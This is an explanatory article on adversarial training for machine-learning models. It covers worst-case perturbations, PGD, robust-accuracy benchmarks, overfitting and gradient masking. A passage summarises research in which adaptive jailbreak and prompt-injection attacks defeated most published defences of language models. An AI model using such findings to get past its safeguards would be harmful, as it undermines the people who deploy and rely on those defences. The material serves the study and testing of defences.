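# Adversarial training with borderline and deceptive samples: what it achieves and where it fails against strategic inputs

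## Samples, decision boundaries and kinds of attacker

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers build inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, label them correctly, and add them to its training data. Early work focused on image classifiers, after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate neural networks misclassify images. Developers now also apply versions of the method to language models, including those that grade other models' answers.

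How well adversarial training works depends a good deal on who chooses the inputs afterwards. A model trained on one batch of deceptive inputs may do well on similar ones but badly against a person who studies the model and writes new ones.

### Scores, boundaries and samples

A spam filter, for example, turns each message into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and computes a score from them. In the simplest design, a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, s(x) = w·x + b, where x is the message's list of numbers, w the fixed weights and b the constant. Messages that score above zero go to the junk folder and the rest to the inbox.

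The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict switches, here the messages that score exactly zero. The margin of a correctly classified message is the gap between its score and zero. Researchers also measure margin as the distance from the boundary in input space. For a linear classifier, the shortest such distance is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. A small change can therefore flip the verdict whenever the score is small compared with ‖w‖. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives this condition for linear classifiers in general.

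A perturbation set contains the changes to an input that a defence is meant to withstand. For images, it usually allows each pixel's value to change by at most ε. Another option is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. For email, the set might allow the insertion of up to twenty words.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that the model gets it wrong although its correct label is unchanged. For example, a spammer takes a message that the filter catches and pastes in ordinary office chat until the weighted sum drops below zero, but the message is still spam. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x when the distance between them is at most ε and the model's outputs differ. This definition doesn't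 include the true label, so it assumes that ε is too small for the label to change. That assumption is reasonable for pixels but less reliable for text, where inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A borderline sample lies close to either the line between the true classes or the filter's decision boundary. A weekly offer from a shop where the reader once bought shoes is near the first, because people would disagree about whether it is spam. A plainly legitimate note from a colleague that scores −0.02 is near the second, though a person would see no reason for it. A message can be borderline in either sense without its sender intending it.

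A deceptive sample is deliberately made to look as if it belongs to one class when it belongs to another. A common example is a phishing email that imitates a bank's logo and tone. If a filter catches the email, it is still deceptive, but it is not an adversarial example for that filter.

### Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack

Adversarial examples take work to find, while random noise takes almost none to generate. Simple arithmetic explains most of why training on noisy inputs is still not enough.

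An attacker who knows the signs of a linear model's weights can move every input coordinate in the harmful direction. If the model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and each coordinate can move by 0.01, each one shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they shift it by 1.0. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general shift as ε × m × n, where ε is the change per coordinate and m is the average size of the n weights. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total shift has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The attacker therefore needs only half of the available shift to overcome a margin of 0.5, while random changes would have to produce a shift of 50 standard deviations. This difference grows with the number of dimensions, because the attacker's shift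 is proportional to n and the standard deviation of the random shift is proportional to √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. They set ε to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random steps of ±ε on each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε. Adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

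The arithmetic is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's exact counts showed that a line in an attack direction crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. So near-linearity probably doesn't explain the vulnerability of deep networks, or at least not all of it.

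Random noise fails whether or not that explanation is correct. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers a single input at distance d from a locally flat piece of boundary, with noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r ≥ d around it. The chance that the noise crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2), which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n. In the example above, the weight vector has length 1, so d is 0.5. A step of 0.01 on every coordinate also has length 1, and setting r to 1 gives a bound below one in 10^624.

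Their next model has two classes of data, each spread through a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2d apart and a flat boundary halfway between. As n grows, the classifier's accuracy approaches 100%, yet an adversarial perturbation only slightly longer than d can change the classification of nearly every input. Random perturbations almost never do this, but the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the model's error) points straight at the boundary. Versions of these results hold for curved boundaries, if the curve is not too steep.

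Sutton and colleagues also consider two half-balls of data whose flat faces meet with no gap. In this case, random noise changes the classification of a share of inputs that does not vanish as n grows. If there is any fixed gap between the classes, that share falls to zero as n grows. So a modest margin, though desirable, hides the weakness from engineers who test with random noise.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used a separate network for each pair of classes. On nine representative pairs, the median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient attack flipped the classification of a median of 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. The team then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images, at up to five times the length of the smallest successful attack. In the median pair, 2.6% of the images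 were misclassified at least once. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%. ImageNet photographs have 150,528 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, and noise at ten times the length flipped the classification of only 2.5% of vulnerable images for one standard network and 1.4% for another, which fits the theory.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, drawing new noise each time an image came up. The table gives averages over the same nine pairs, calculated from their results on test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

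| Noise per pixel in training | Test accuracy | Correct images that the attack flips | Mean length of smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| up to ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| up to ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| up to ±1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The heaviest noise reduced accuracy by nine points and left the share of vulnerable images unchanged. The last column shows that attacks had to be longer as the noise increased, but only the heaviest noise exceeded the figure for no noise. Even that gain may not be real because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the images near the boundary are the ones a less accurate network gets wrong anyway, and those images are left out of the count. The test also allowed attacks as long as 5, several times the typical length needed, so the share of images flipped is a crude measure. A tighter limit might have shown clearer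 differences between the networks.

Adversarial training uses the worst point in the perturbation set instead of a typical one. This makes it a min-max problem, in which training minimises the largest error an attacker can cause.

### What attackers know, and when they choose

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

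"Black-box" covers both attackers who can query the model and attackers who have no access to it, so it is better to speak of full access, query access only, and no access. Attackers with query access can try inputs and see the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further separates those who see the model's scores from those who see only its final output. Scores let an attacker tell whether the last attempt moved closer to the decision boundary, and not only whether it crossed. An attacker with no access has to build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

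Assuming that an attacker has full access is often unrealistic. Anderson and colleagues still defend testing against such an attacker to guard against the worst case, and security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows the design.

A static attack is fixed before the defence exists or made without regard to it, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category, but an attacker can adapt with very little knowledge. For example, a spammer with a free mail account can send himself fifty variants of a message and keep the ones that reach the inbox. An engineer who has all the model's weights but only reruns last year's list of known attacks is running a static test. The spammer's messages are strategically crafted inputs, which an opponent with a goal (and usually a budget) chooses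 in response to how the model decides.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and some against prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so the results show that these defences can be broken but give little indication of how much computing power that takes.

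The gap is smaller in other tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the success rate of the best attack, averaged over defences, rose when the attacks became adaptive. It went from 21.7% to 41.8% on the model Qwen3-4B and increased by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Static tests overstate some defences more than others, so they don't always rank defences correctly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on the model GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better on static attacks let through 57.4% of adaptive ones, while the other let through 37.0%.

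### Two things called transfer

The literature uses "transfer" for two phenomena, one of which helps attackers and the other defenders.

Attack transfer means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Attackers without access to the target model rely on it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on their ordinary network fooled their adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and that examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, under assumptions about how the data arise, that two classifiers which rarely disagree on ordinary inputs must share adversarial perturbations. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so accuracy itself pushes models towards common weaknesses, and some transfer is to be expected.

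Robustness transfer occurs when training a model to resist one kind of input also helps it resist another. Defenders want this because they can't train on every possible attack. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that transfer is inconsistent. Training image classifiers against elastic deformations, which stretch and bend a picture, gave poor protection against some other changes and sometimes made the classifiers more vulnerable to them.

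For some pairs of perturbations, the task itself creates the conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses a simple problem in which one strong feature at a known position reveals the class, and many other features are each weakly correlated with it. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes to every pixel, but an attacker who shifts the image by up to three pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it. A model that ignores those positions and adds up the weak features withstands the shift, but is vulnerable to small changes that add up over many coordinates, as in the 10,000-weight example.

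### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The denominator includes inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. In the CIFAR-10 noise experiment, robust accuracy under the gradient attack works out at about 9% for networks trained without noise and 8% for those trained with the most noise.

A figure measured under a stated attack is an upper limit on the accuracy the model would keep against the best possible attacker, because a better attack can only lower it. Many image researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack became popular in response to a checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to use adaptive and varied attacks and to confirm that each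 has run to completion. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model, but its method stays the same whatever the defence, so it cannot replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target cases, in which the attacker gets the outcome it wants. For a judge (a language model that grades other outputs), the corresponding measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct. In spam filtering, a false positive is a good message sent to the junk folder, so the spammer wants false negatives instead. A judge that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate needs to be read alongside how often the judge accepts right answers.

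The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the success rate per target case. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of 2,000 random perturbations flipped its classification. One picture of a cat flipped on 83 of the 2,000 (4.15%) and one picture of an aeroplane on 4 (0.2%), but each counts as one vulnerable image. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the aeroplane's rate of 0.2%, that chance is 18% after 100 attempts and 98% after 2,000.

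Real attempts are seldom independent. Resending the same input to a deterministic model adds nothing after the first try, while an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. An attack success rate of 2% may therefore be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on how many tries the attacker gets and whether one success is enough.

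## Training against worst-case perturbations

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The min-max objective of adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss in its perturbation set:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation in the set S, and L for the loss. E is the average over the data.

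Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this objective to describe attacks and defences together. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. They pointed out that a small enough worst-case loss on an input guarantees that no change in S can fool the model there. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for large networks, so developers search for a perturbation with high loss and hope that it is close to the worst one.

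### One training step

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by up to 8. Each search for a high-loss perturbation starts at a random point within those limits. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value ends up more than 8 away from its original, the program moves it back to the limit, a step called projection. After seven rounds, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, still paired with its correct label. The next time the same image comes up, the search starts from a new random point and uses the updated weights.

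Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and can be changed to anything between 92 and 108. If the random start moves it to 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which projection reduces to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it uses gradient ascent.

The final weight update could lower the loss at the point the search found but raise it elsewhere in the set. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, rules this out for small updates if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on the PGD examples fell consistently during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

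### A linear classifier with two features

For a linear classifier, there is no need to search for the worst perturbation because the signs of the weights determine it. This perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 to attack a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

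Suppose an input has features (0.5, 0.2) and label +1, and the attacker can move each feature by 0.3. The table compares two sets of weights, with the constant b set to zero. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), the usual one for this kind of classifier.

| Weights | Margin | Worst-case margin | Loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

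The weights (1, 4) look better on the original input, but the attacker can defeat them by pushing the second feature from 0.2 down to −0.1, which makes its weight of 4 count against the right answer. The first feature can only fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so it still supports the right answer, but its weight is only 1.

The two kinds of training differ after a single weight update. Starting from (1, 4) with a learning rate of 1, ordinary training adds 0.21 × (0.5, 0.2) to the weights, giving about (1.11, 4.04). Adversarial training uses the attacked input, so it adds 0.55 × (0.2, −0.1), giving about (1.11, 3.95). Further adversarial updates keep shrinking the weight on the reversible feature while it is positive. If it became negative, the attacker would push the feature the other way and the updates would raise the weight again. On this one example, adversarial training therefore drives that weight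 towards zero, so the model comes to rely entirely on the feature that the attacker can't reverse.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In adversarial training, the term is inside the loss function, so its effect can fade once the margins are large, while the weight-decay penalty remains. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network trained well on attacks with ε at 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left it stuck at over 5% error on the training data.

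### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method applies the linear calculation to a neural network, using a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the attacked images and the originals equal weight in training. The method takes little compute, but a gradient describes a curved loss only near the point where it was computed, so after a jump of ε the chosen direction may no longer raise the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step.

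Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist where such searches rarely end.

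When ε was large, networks trained on single-step attacks fitted those attacks but had no resistance to PGD, and they also did poorly on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the small variety of images that a single-step attack produces, which a network can learn to handle specifically. For smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

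Single-step tests are unreliable too. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 (ε = 0.7) on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier could reach 70% on identical pictures, so the reported accuracy reflected how weak the attack was.

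The extra steps make training slower. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Networks also need to be larger, because the decision boundary has to go around a box of allowed changes for each image instead of a single point. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class, even though the same networks could learn the ordinary task. For CIFAR-10, they made their network's layers ten times wider.

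### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The wide network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy were weaker, and the network still classified 64.2% of images correctly when seven-step PGD was run on the copy. The 45.8% was a large advance in 2017, but researchers have since improved on the attack used to measure it.

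*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation when they classify an input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. A large study cited in the paper re-evaluated defences with AutoAttack and improved on almost all of the original evaluations. Croce and colleagues still invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack.

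In one collection of downloadable models, an ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. The best entry reaches 73.71%. The best entry from 2019 reaches 59.53%, compared with 65.87% for 2020, 66.56% for 2021 and 71.07% for 2023. The newest entries date from 2024, so the current record may be higher.

Much of the progress came from more training data. One 2020 paper has two entries with the same network design. The one trained with extra images scores 65.87%, and the other scores 57.14%. Developers later turned to image generators, which can supply as many training images as the budget allows.

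The 73.71% belongs to Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of differing quality. Then they fitted the loss to a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on the quality of the images. By this formula, a leading network from 2023 was too large for the number of images it had seen. That network had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one of 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%. Their best result took a larger network and 500 million images, about seven-eighths of them synthetic.

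The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is roughly where they place human performance. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network took a little over 10^21. The exact figures are unreliable because the extrapolation is so long, and especially because it is based on a single type of network. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that scaling up the present method will close the gap.

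Part of the gap may come from test images that the attack made unrecognisable as their labelled class. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. If people could also recognise every attacked image that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% overall. The team judged that 727 of the images were no longer recognisable as their labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

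A panel of three colleagues is small, and other people might have drawn the line elsewhere. The result is still a problem for the benchmark, because an adversarial example is supposed to keep its correct label, and by this estimate about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images can lose theirs within the allowed perturbation of 8/255.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by almost eight points from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training. On MNIST, the loss is small, and accuracy can even improve. Their MNIST network went from 99.2% to 98.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used weaker attacks in training, reduced one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network's error averaged 0.78%.

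Recent CIFAR-10 results suggest that developers can recover most of the lost accuracy with a much larger network and far more data, though few would use such resources for 32-by-32-pixel pictures. In the collection that Croce and colleagues maintain, the ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images. The most robust network scores 93.68%, but it is much larger and was trained with hundreds of millions of additional images. The 2020 entry without extra data scores 85.29%.

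Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, think that some of the loss is avoidable. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and identified the training images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual ε could make it misclassify. When they limited perturbations of these images to that tenth, robust accuracy barely changed and accuracy on unaltered images improved. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images badly damaged robustness. Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on images already close to the decision boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. The experiment covers one fairly small network, so it is at best weak evidence about the large ones at the top of the rankings.

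### Overfitting to the training attacks

If adversarial training goes on too long, a network may keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images after its resistance on new images has stalled or begun to fall. Rice and colleagues studied this problem, called robust overfitting, in their 2020 paper *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

Accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to when adversarial training should stop. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their error on unaltered validation images (held back from training to monitor progress) had become very flat while the error on attacked validation images was still changing, so they used the error on attacked images to decide how long to train.

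Single-step training has a more dramatic failure, called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero within a few passes through the training data, often within one. At the same time, accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply and can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who monitors only the single-step attack would think training was going unusually well.

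In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network that had collapsed in this way after training with ε at 8/255. Single-step attacks of size 6/255 had little success against it, but attacks of size 2/255 in the same direction did much better. This makes sense if the network learned to classify the original image and the full-size perturbation correctly but still made errors on some perturbations in between. PGD moves in small steps and can reach those intermediate perturbations, while a single large step skips them.

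They also found an early warning in two gradients that training already computes, one at the starting point and one at the perturbed point. If the loss is close to linear between these points, the gradients point in nearly the same direction. In a CIFAR-10 run, their similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, while the accuracies against single-step and multi-step attacks didn't visibly separate until around batch 3,825.

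Their remedy, SORA, uses these gradients to set the size of the single step. It keeps a running average v of p·g′/‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient at the starting point, p is the list of its signs, and g′ is the gradient at the perturbed point. The largest step is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε. With ε at 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a largest step of 0.04, or about 10/255, and any v above about 0.68 gives the cap of 16/255. Each colour value of each pixel then gets its own random step between zero and that maximum. This takes almost no extra computation because SORA uses gradients from the previous batch.

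The table compares SORA with plain single-step training and two earlier remedies. N-FGSM adds more random noise before the step. AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than their originals, which become common when a network collapses. PathMNIST contains medical images, and ImageNet-100 contains photographs in a hundred classes. All results use the same type of network with ε at 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

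| Training method | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, robust | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, the remedies designed around standard benchmarks failed almost completely. The comparison used one fixed configuration for each method, but Teymourian and colleagues say they also tried tuning the older methods, and either found nothing that worked on PathMNIST or lost a good deal of performance on other data sets such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, SORA beats AAER by only 1.4 points in robust accuracy, and its advantage is mostly in accuracy on unaltered photographs.

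The adaptive step accounts for most of the effect. Without it, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each colour value lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the method used the largest possible step almost throughout, so adaptation had little effect there. SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST was about ten points higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so a short PGD test can still be unreliable when a method avoids collapse.

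Single-step training can also leave a network with gradients that mislead attackers, so a good loss curve is not enough to establish that the network is robust. Attacks made on other models expose this weakness.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

The min-max objective's guarantee covers only perturbations within the limits used in training, and protection can fail soon beyond them. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε at 0.3. Its accuracy was as high or higher against attacks with a smaller ε, but it dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

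The set of allowed perturbations depends on how their size is measured. *RobustBench* has separate rankings for a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value and a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the whole change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Changing a single colour value by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean limit but is about 16 times the per-value limit. Neither set contains the other, so training on one leaves part of the other uncovered.

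Resistance to one kind of perturbation sometimes carries over to another. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained only against perturbations with a per-pixel limit, stayed fairly accurate under PGD attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 4.5, enough to confuse a person on some digits. These attacks relied on gradients, though, and a stronger search might have found more adversarial examples. Developers can also train on several perturbation sets together, but some sets conflict, as small pixel changes and image shifts can.

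Adversarially trained networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones on corruptions that no attacker chose, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog seems to be an unusually bad case, since they also report that adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of corruption in the same benchmark. But an attacker who learns that a classifier was adversarially trained against small pixel changes has a reason to try fog first.

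A network can have gaps in its robustness even when the attacker uses only the kind and size of change it was trained against. The min-max objective averages over all the images the model might be given, but training covers only the areas around a finite number of them. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a collection of robust regions around the training images, with an unnecessarily fragmented boundary between them. A new image that falls between these regions may be easy to attack, or the network may misclassify it without any attack.

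Brightening a photograph by 10% changes a pixel value of 200 to 220. That is well outside the allowed change of 8, though nobody would relabel the photograph. An attacker could brighten a picture slightly and then look for a small perturbation of the brightened version, in a region where training may have had few examples, known as a blind spot. More training images leave fewer blind spots, which may be one reason extra data has helped so much on CIFAR-10. The benchmark can't measure how much of the problem remains, because its test images come from the same source as its training images.

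Developers have tried to widen the coverage by looking for better training examples. In *TWINFUZZ*, Dai, Mo and colleagues borrow fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds many mutated inputs to a system to find failures. They use two networks, one with adversarial training and one that is easier to fool. Starting with images made by standard attacks, they keep those on which the two networks agree. They reason that the weaker network is usually wrong about an attacked image, so if the stronger one gives the same answer, the image probably lies close to the stronger network's decision boundary. They discard images that no longer look enough like the originals and mutate the rest in directions that raise both the loss and the network's uncertainty. The stronger network is then trained further on the collected images.

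Choosing images by agreement requires no labels, so the search is easy to run on a large scale. Agreement is a rough guide, though, since two networks can agree because both are right. Dai and colleagues tested the method on six data sets and report that it improved robustness more than earlier fuzzing tools did, both against attacks used in the original training and against others. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly; the largest drop in their results was 1.6 points, for a small network on ImageNet.

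However, their comparison with two earlier tools used the attacks DeepFool, BIM and MIM. All three use gradients to compute small changes to pixels, much as PGD does. Doing well against them is evidence that the training didn't depend too closely on one search procedure, but it is little evidence that the model can handle fog, shifts or a brighter picture.

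## Adding attacks made on other models: ensemble adversarial training

Training a network on its own single-step attacks can lower its training loss by weakening those attacks, without making the network much harder to fool. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this fault in two large image classifiers. They addressed it by taking some of the training attacks from other networks.

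### How a network can weaken its own training attacks

In the min-max problem, the network's weights determine both how it classifies an attacked image and the gradient from which the training program computes the attack. Training can therefore reduce the loss on attacked images either by making the network classify every image in the perturbation set correctly or by making its gradient at the original image point away from the changes that would fool it. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, because the training loss is low even though the network is still vulnerable.

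Suppose an image can change in only one direction, by anything from −8 to +8. The loss is 0.1 at the original image and at −8, but 3.0 at +8. If the loss rises just to the right of the original, a single-step attack jumps to +8, where the loss is 3.0, and the weight update reduces that loss. But an update could instead bend the loss curve slightly near the original, so that it rises to the left. The attack then jumps to −8 and the training loss drops to 0.1, while the loss at +8 is still 3.0.

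An attack computed on a different network doesn't depend on this bend and may go straight to +8. An attacker with full access can also get past the bend by taking a short random step before computing the gradient, for example to +2, where the curve may rise to the right again. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient doesn't point toward them.

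Tramèr and colleagues looked for masking in an Inception v3 network, a standard image classifier, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks. Kurakin's team had found that the network resisted these attacks and that multi-step attacks rarely transferred between networks. The team had therefore concluded that the network would also withstand attackers who had no access to it.

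The single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could produce on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average length of the gradient at the original images had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat there.

With pixel changes of up to 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under single-step attacks computed on itself, but 35.6% under attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3 and 36.3% under attacks computed on Inception v4. An attacker with full access to the network should never do worse than one without, so the 26.6% figure could not be a fair measure of robustness. When the team added a random step of half the permitted size before the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps produced an error rate of only 58.3%, so a random first step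 worked better against this network than following the gradient.

The attacks had also become weaker in general. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This is worse than ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns to handle one kind of attack that still harms other networks.

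Adding the random step to training doesn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way classified over 90% of digits correctly under the randomised single-step attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Borrowing attacks from fixed networks

Ensemble adversarial training starts with a few pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch of training images, the program picks either one of these networks or the network being trained. It uses single-step attacks on the chosen network to alter half the images in the batch, keeping their correct labels. Then it updates the weights of the network being trained.

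Training updates don't change the fixed networks' gradients, so distorting the loss surface of the network in training can't weaken attacks generated from those gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call this decoupling the attacks from the model. These attacks are still useful for training because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. They also take little compute, since developers can generate them once for the whole training set.

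The team derived a guarantee from existing theory about models trained on data from several sources. For a network trained on N borrowed attacks, the difference between its training loss and its expected loss on a future attack is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

R measures how flexible the family of possible networks is. Both R and the last term shrink as N grows. D measures how much the training attacks differ from the future one. Any two networks in the family agree at some rate on the images from a training attack, and at some rate on those from the future attack. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of networks, averaged over the training attacks.

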